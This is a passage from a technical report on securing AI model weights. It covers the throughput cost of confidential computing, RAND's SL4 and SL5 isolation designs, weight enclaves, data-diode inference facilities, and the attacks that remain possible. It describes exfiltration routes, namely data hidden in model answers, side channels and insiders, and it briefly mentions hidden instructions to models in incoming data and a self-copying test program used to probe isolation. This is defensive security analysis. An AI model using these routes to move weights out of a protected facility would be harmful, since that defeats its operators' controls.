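NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 settings in its results lost 2 percent or less. The average loss was about 5 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3 percent with prompts of 8,192.

The two results for standard and modified software on a single B200 show how much depends on configuration. Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. It slows communication between the processor and the accelerator, and the processor has to send the accelerator many small instructions for every round of tokens. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, or about 12 more. One program, vLLM, sent about 185 instructions per round:

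185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With eight requests at a time, a round took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 milliseconds in confidential mode, which cut throughput by a third. The added time stays about the same when the server handles more requests per round, so it matters less on a busy server. The operator can also bundle the instructions so that the processor sends a whole sequence at once. In a simplified test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

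A second delay comes from reading the finished tokens. Normally, the accelerator starts the next round while the processor is still collecting the results of the last one. Confidential mode makes the accelerator wait, which reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by 34 to 39 percent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid removed this wait by moving the collection onto a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. NVIDIA's test also used software with this change.

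Bundling and a separate thread can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight accelerators, the slowdown was 14 percent when each answer had 256 tokens and about 1 percent when it had 2,048, because most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt. Single runs varied by about two percentage points. The setting that showed a 1.1 percent slowdown in one run showed 4.8 percent in another, and repeated tests gave about 3 percent. On four accelerators, the slowdown fell to 1.5 percent, and the service still produced 94 percent as many tokens as on eight.

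A developer who normally needs 1,000 accelerators would need about 31 more to make up for a 3 percent loss of throughput and about 540 more for a 35 percent loss. Capacity can also run out sooner than the percentage loss suggests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in normal mode. They advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar H100 machines. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that a developer with newer accelerators and modified software needs much less extra capacity.

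Confidential mode also makes the service harder to maintain. It disables the accelerator's detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak information about protected data. Engineers diagnosing a slow model have to rely on its total speed and what they can observe on the CPU.

### From experiment to product

RAND judged in 2024 that confidential computing for AI wasn't yet ready for production, but strongly recommended it for models at SL4 and SL5 once it became available. Two years later, a customer can rent a confidential H100 server from Google Cloud, as Wang and colleagues did, and NVIDIA supports encrypted operation across eight Blackwell accelerators. Performance is also less of an objection than it was, at least for operators who can modify their serving software.

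NVIDIA also publishes a reference architecture for running closed models in a customer's own data centre. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after attestation. A bank could then run a commercial model on its own machines without sending its data to the developer, and without being able to copy the model. This arrangement relies on the TEE far more than hosting the model in the developer's own building does, because the customer owns the hardware and can open it at any time. Since TEE.fail, a developer who offers this arrangement has to trust the customer not to attack the servers.

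An architecture can be available without anyone using it for their most valuable weights. Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without confidential computing. They also note that the protection covers only supported hardware. If a model runs on a hundred servers and one of them lacks a TEE, an attacker who compromises that server can read its share of the weights, or all of them if it holds a complete copy.

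### Computing on encrypted weights

A TEE has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because it lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An attacker who took over the processor, the accelerator and the inference program would still not find any readable weights.

Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for large models. An encrypted number takes up much more space than the original, and each operation adds a little random error. After enough multiplications, the computer has to run a slow procedure to remove the error. It also has to use long sequences of additions and multiplications to approximate a language model's other steps, such as the formula that turns attention scores into proportions.

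Moon, Yoo and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system THOR took about ten minutes on one accelerator to process a short text with BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights. A model with 70 billion weights is more than 600 times as large. If the time grew in proportion, a single pass, which yields one token of an answer, would take over four days. This is a rough extrapolation, and faster methods have appeared since, but four days per token is far too slow for practical use. THOR also encrypts only the customer's text and leaves the weights readable on the server. Encrypting the weights as well would slow each multiplication further.

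## What do physically isolated inference facilities add?

Physical isolation limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program that can read the weights. An isolated facility still has a narrow port, but hardware sets the port's limits. An intruder can reprogram a server, and perhaps a firewall, but can't make a slow cable faster without entering the building. In the strictest designs, only people inside a guarded network can reach the port.

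### Limits built into the hardware

For SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose computers at critical points. The weights stay in a "protected setup", which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could provide one.

Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, has to limit how much data leaves this area. RAND suggests that all network connections, including those to the developer's own offices, should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though it says the figure needs more research. At SL3, a comparable limit applies only to staff who run their own code on the weights.

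All traffic also has to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. RAND names field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the owner configures for one task, and application-specific integrated circuits, which the manufacturer builds for one task. Such a chip might accept an inference request, check its format and pass it on. It has no operating system for a malicious request to take over. The circuit may still contain design errors, so RAND wants it to have very few features.

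Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. The security team then tests the isolation by running a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, while a team searches by hand for other ways out.

### How slow does the link have to be?

For a 1-terabyte model to take a year to leave, the link can carry

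(10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

This is about a quarter of a megabit per second, or four to five times the speed of a dial-up modem. RAND's limit of 5 percent a year is one-twentieth of this rate.

| Link speed | Time for the full 1 TB | Time at 14-fold compression | Answers the link can carry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes | About 560,000 |
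| 254 kilobits per second | 1 year | 26 days | About 140 |
| 12.7 kilobits per second (5 percent a year) | 20 years | 17 months | About 7 |

The last column assumes plain text at 50 tokens per second for each answer. If the operator compressed answers to 1 bit per token, the slower links could carry about 5,000 and 250 answers at once. The times assume the thief uses the whole link, and he would need longer if he had to hide the data in genuine answers.

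The compression ratio comes from Brown and colleagues, who reached it on a small model with little loss. RAND advises operators to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. A thief might copy only four bits of each weight, and even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might give him dangerous capabilities.

### RAND's two options for SL5

For SL5, RAND's 2024 report offers two ways to store the weights. One is on a network completely isolated from the outside world. Data leaves only rarely, on encrypted discs or similar media, after several people have reviewed and approved it. Each disc can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month in any form.

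That monthly figure suits only very large models. At that rate, the full weights of a 1-terabyte model could leave in 20 months, and a 14-fold compressed copy in about six weeks. The SL4 limit for the same model would be only 50 gigabytes a year. The two limits are equal for a 12-terabyte model. For smaller models, the isolated network depends more on the people who review each disc.

A network with no outside connections can't serve customers, so RAND's other option is a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that holds a cryptographic key. The module signs or decrypts data on request but never outputs the key. The organisations that issue the web's security certificates protect their most important keys with these modules.

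RAND's version would hold a whole model, answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, and its hardware would have no function for reading out the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other measures, because nobody, including the developer's staff, could use the weights in any other way. But unlike a cryptographic key, which takes up almost no space, a large model needs terabytes of memory and many accelerators that use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat, all inside the sealed enclosure. RAND called for research to develop such devices and judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also asked for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

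### Weight enclaves

The SL5 standard turns these ideas into requirements for a whole organisation. Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The standard describes two nested areas. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network and no parts that the public can reach. Staff work there, and less sensitive models run there. The SL5 network also contains weight enclaves, which hold every system that reads the weights directly, whether for training, inference or research. A researcher in the outer network sends a prompt into an enclave and gets an answer, so the enclave has a narrow port of its own.

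Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers therefore can't work in the usual way, typing a command, looking at the result and typing another. Model-written experiments run in confined machines in the outer network.

Hardware caps the data that leaves each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. They assume that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where that isn't true, the operator needs other controls. To save bandwidth, the operator can combine results inside the enclave, or have the strongest model send out only a plan, which a weaker model in the outer network then carries out. The standard gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

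Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The outer network can span several cities, so "air-gapped" means that it has no connection to other people's networks, although its cables may cross public ground. Each of these links has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware doesn't expose the data. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area also has to run through hardened conduits with alarms, even though it is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

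Besides encrypted links between accelerators, the standard requires each accelerator to control access to its own memory. Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relies on a trusted execution environment in the main processor to isolate the accelerator's memory.

Approved operations can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one operation copies a block of numbers into temporary memory and another returns the contents of that memory as output. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run them in sequence to extract weights. The accelerator could refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list, or developers could merge small operations into larger ones and check each larger one for leaks. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method will work for training and research.

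### A prompt's path through one-way links

In August 2026, RAND proposed the secure inference data centre, an SL5 facility that runs only finished models. Its design divides the system into partitions that communicate through one-way links called data diodes and formally verified protocols.

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end. The receiving end has no light source, so no program there can send anything back, even if an attacker controls the whole machine. Ordinary internet connections don't work over a diode, because they require the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived. The sender can't learn whether a message got through, so it repeats its messages or adds extra bits that let the receiver repair errors.

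Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can't do this, because even an 8-byte message has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need 585 years to try them all. Formal verification is practical mainly for small programs, and RAND's design keeps features to a minimum.

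The following example shows how a facility built from these parts could handle a request. RAND's own layout may divide the work differently.

1. An analyst types a prompt at a terminal in the guarded area. A gateway turns it into a message of fixed length and gives it a request number.
2. The message crosses the inbound diode to an input checker, which discards anything in the wrong format. The checker also sends the request number to an output checker over a separate diode.
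3. The prompt crosses another diode to the inference server, which computes the answer. Staff brought the weights into this partition earlier on encrypted media.
4. The answer crosses a diode to the output checker, which discards it unless it matches an open request and has a permitted length.
5. The outbound diode carries the answer to the gateway at a capped speed, and the gateway uses the request number to find the right analyst.

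Each link runs one way, but the links form a loop, so data can still travel in both directions. The diodes therefore don't stop a leak by themselves, but they ensure that data can leave only at a known point. An attacker who takes over the input checker can't send anything back through the inbound link. The inbound link can be fast enough for long documents while the outbound link stays slow. An outsider can't send anything directly to the output checker and would first have to compromise a machine that feeds it.

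The proofs cover how the checkers handle messages but not what an answer means. If a compromised server hides stolen data in its choice of words, the answer still has the right format and passes the checks.

Diodes are also useful for monitoring. In its SL4 benchmark, RAND recommends sending activity logs through a diode to a separate isolated network, so that an intruder can't delete evidence of the attack.

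### What attackers can still do

The table applies the five attacker positions to a facility that combines these measures.

| Position | What isolation changes | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The public has no access | An authorised user can copy the model's behaviour or send malicious prompts |
| Outside interceptor | No user traffic crosses the internet | Attack the encrypted links between sites |
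| Inside interceptor | Encryption and shielding protect traffic in the enclave | Use a tampered network device |
| Server intruder | He can run only signed code, unless he exploits a flaw in it, and the outbound link is slow | Hide data in answers, up to the cap |
| Host controller | Guards, escorts and tamper protection keep him from the hardware | Recruit staff or alter the hardware before delivery |

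An intruder on the server who wants to send data out through the model's answers needs an accomplice who can read them. On a public service, anyone can open an account to do this. In an isolated facility, the intruder has to recruit an authorised user or take over a user's terminal, and then get the data out of the building. The cap makes stealing weights this way very slow, but no cap protects short secrets such as keys.

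An air gap makes intrusion harder but not impossible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack routes. The facility still needs software, training data and documents from outside, and any of these can carry an attack. The SL5 standard requires staff to hold all external data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with human review of anything suspicious. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening reliably stops a sophisticated attacker from hiding instructions to a model in ordinary-looking data.

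Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and causes small changes in its power supply, and both can carry information through a wall. The standard requires radio shielding and separate power conditioning, and it prohibits windows unless safety codes require them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that operators can save a lot of money by tolerating very slow leaks. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each would take more than three years.

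Insiders remain a serious threat because somebody has to maintain the machines. Under the standard, only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter secured areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. If a facility has 20 such people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being a spy, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one is a spy and a 6 percent chance that at least two are. The two-person rule therefore helps, but 6 percent is still high for a facility meant to resist top-priority espionage. An intelligence service might also deliberately recruit several people, in which case the risks wouldn't be independent. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

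A supplier can compromise the facility before it opens. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all the other security mechanisms. They call for X-ray inspection, electrical tests and lists of approved manufacturers. RAND is stricter at SL5, accepting only hardware that the developer designs itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. Few companies could replace their accelerators with ones that meet this requirement. A hidden function in a chip would still have to send its data through the capped link or the shielding, so there is good reason to buy the capping device from a different supplier.

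Many parts of a data centre's power supply also come from China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map these supply chains and discourage purchases from China. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China could delay deliveries of generators and transformers and hold up repairs after sabotage.

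### What isolation costs

RAND names three operational constraints on secure inference data centres: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Together these rule out much of what commercial AI services now offer. A model without an internet connection can't search the web or work in a customer's online accounts. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer opportunities to insert code, but it also delays improvements and repairs. Engineers can't log in from home to fix a fault. In its 2024 SL5 benchmark, RAND accepts longer outages for the sake of security. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

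Large training runs also become harder, because some developers divide training among several sites that have to exchange updates. If each update were as large as the weights, and sending the weights over the outbound link took a year, a daily exchange would require 365 times the link's capacity. Thiergart and colleagues allow staff to carry such data between enclaves on encrypted media. Their speculative example is a courier who brings the updates once a day, and they admit that distributed training may not be feasible under these rules.

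An operator can't add most of this to an existing building at short notice, because the shielding has to go into the walls and chip makers need years to develop new security features. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on securing US AI development, argues that such a project needs a newly built data centre for the same reason, and puts the lead times for essential infrastructure in years. The nonprofit group behind the SL5 standard wants developers to complete the slow preparations by 2028 or 2029, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice doesn't reach SL5, and developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

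RAND is more optimistic now than it was in 2024. It says that developers can build secure inference data centres today with proven technologies. This is compatible with its earlier judgement if it means that the components are available today, since RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. The task is also narrower, because a facility that runs one finished model on fixed software avoids many of the problems that Thiergart and colleagues face with training and research.

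### Could a public service run this way?

The SL5 standard excludes a public service. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the most capable models will soon be worth more to their developers as automated researchers than as products. If so, a developer could keep its best model in an enclave and sell weaker ones. A company might not accept this, because customers pay for the computers and a competitor might release an equally strong model to the public.

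The volume of text is another obstacle. OpenAI's output in early 2024, about 100 billion words a day, is about 56 megabits per second as plain text. That is 220 times the capacity of the one-year link for a 1-terabyte model, and 22 times that of the equivalent link for a 10-terabyte model. Compressing the answers to 1 bit per token would reduce the traffic to 1.5 megabits per second, which would fit the 10-terabyte model's link. But agents have greatly increased the amount of text since then. The operator could open more facilities, each with its own slow link, but an attacker who got into several of them could steal a different part of the weights from each.

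The case for a public service rests mainly on RAND's proposed sealed device. Its hardware couldn't output the weights, so the operator could connect it to customers and set a higher cap. Users could still copy the model's behaviour by prompting it. Nobody has shown that such a device can run a large model at a reasonable cost.

Isolation is less of a drawback for organisations that have few users and do sensitive work. RAND recommends secure inference data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, largely to protect the users' own data. In 2024, Microsoft provided US intelligence agencies with a version of GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. This shows that some customers will accept a model without internet access, although an air gap alone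 doesn't meet SL5, which also requires measures such as capped outbound links and vetted hardware.

The US government has also begun to work on standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that Guo and Tomlinson's draft responds to the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on the SL5 standard for a workshop that July. A facility for government users would let engineers measure how much work a capped link can support before a company tries to serve the public through one.
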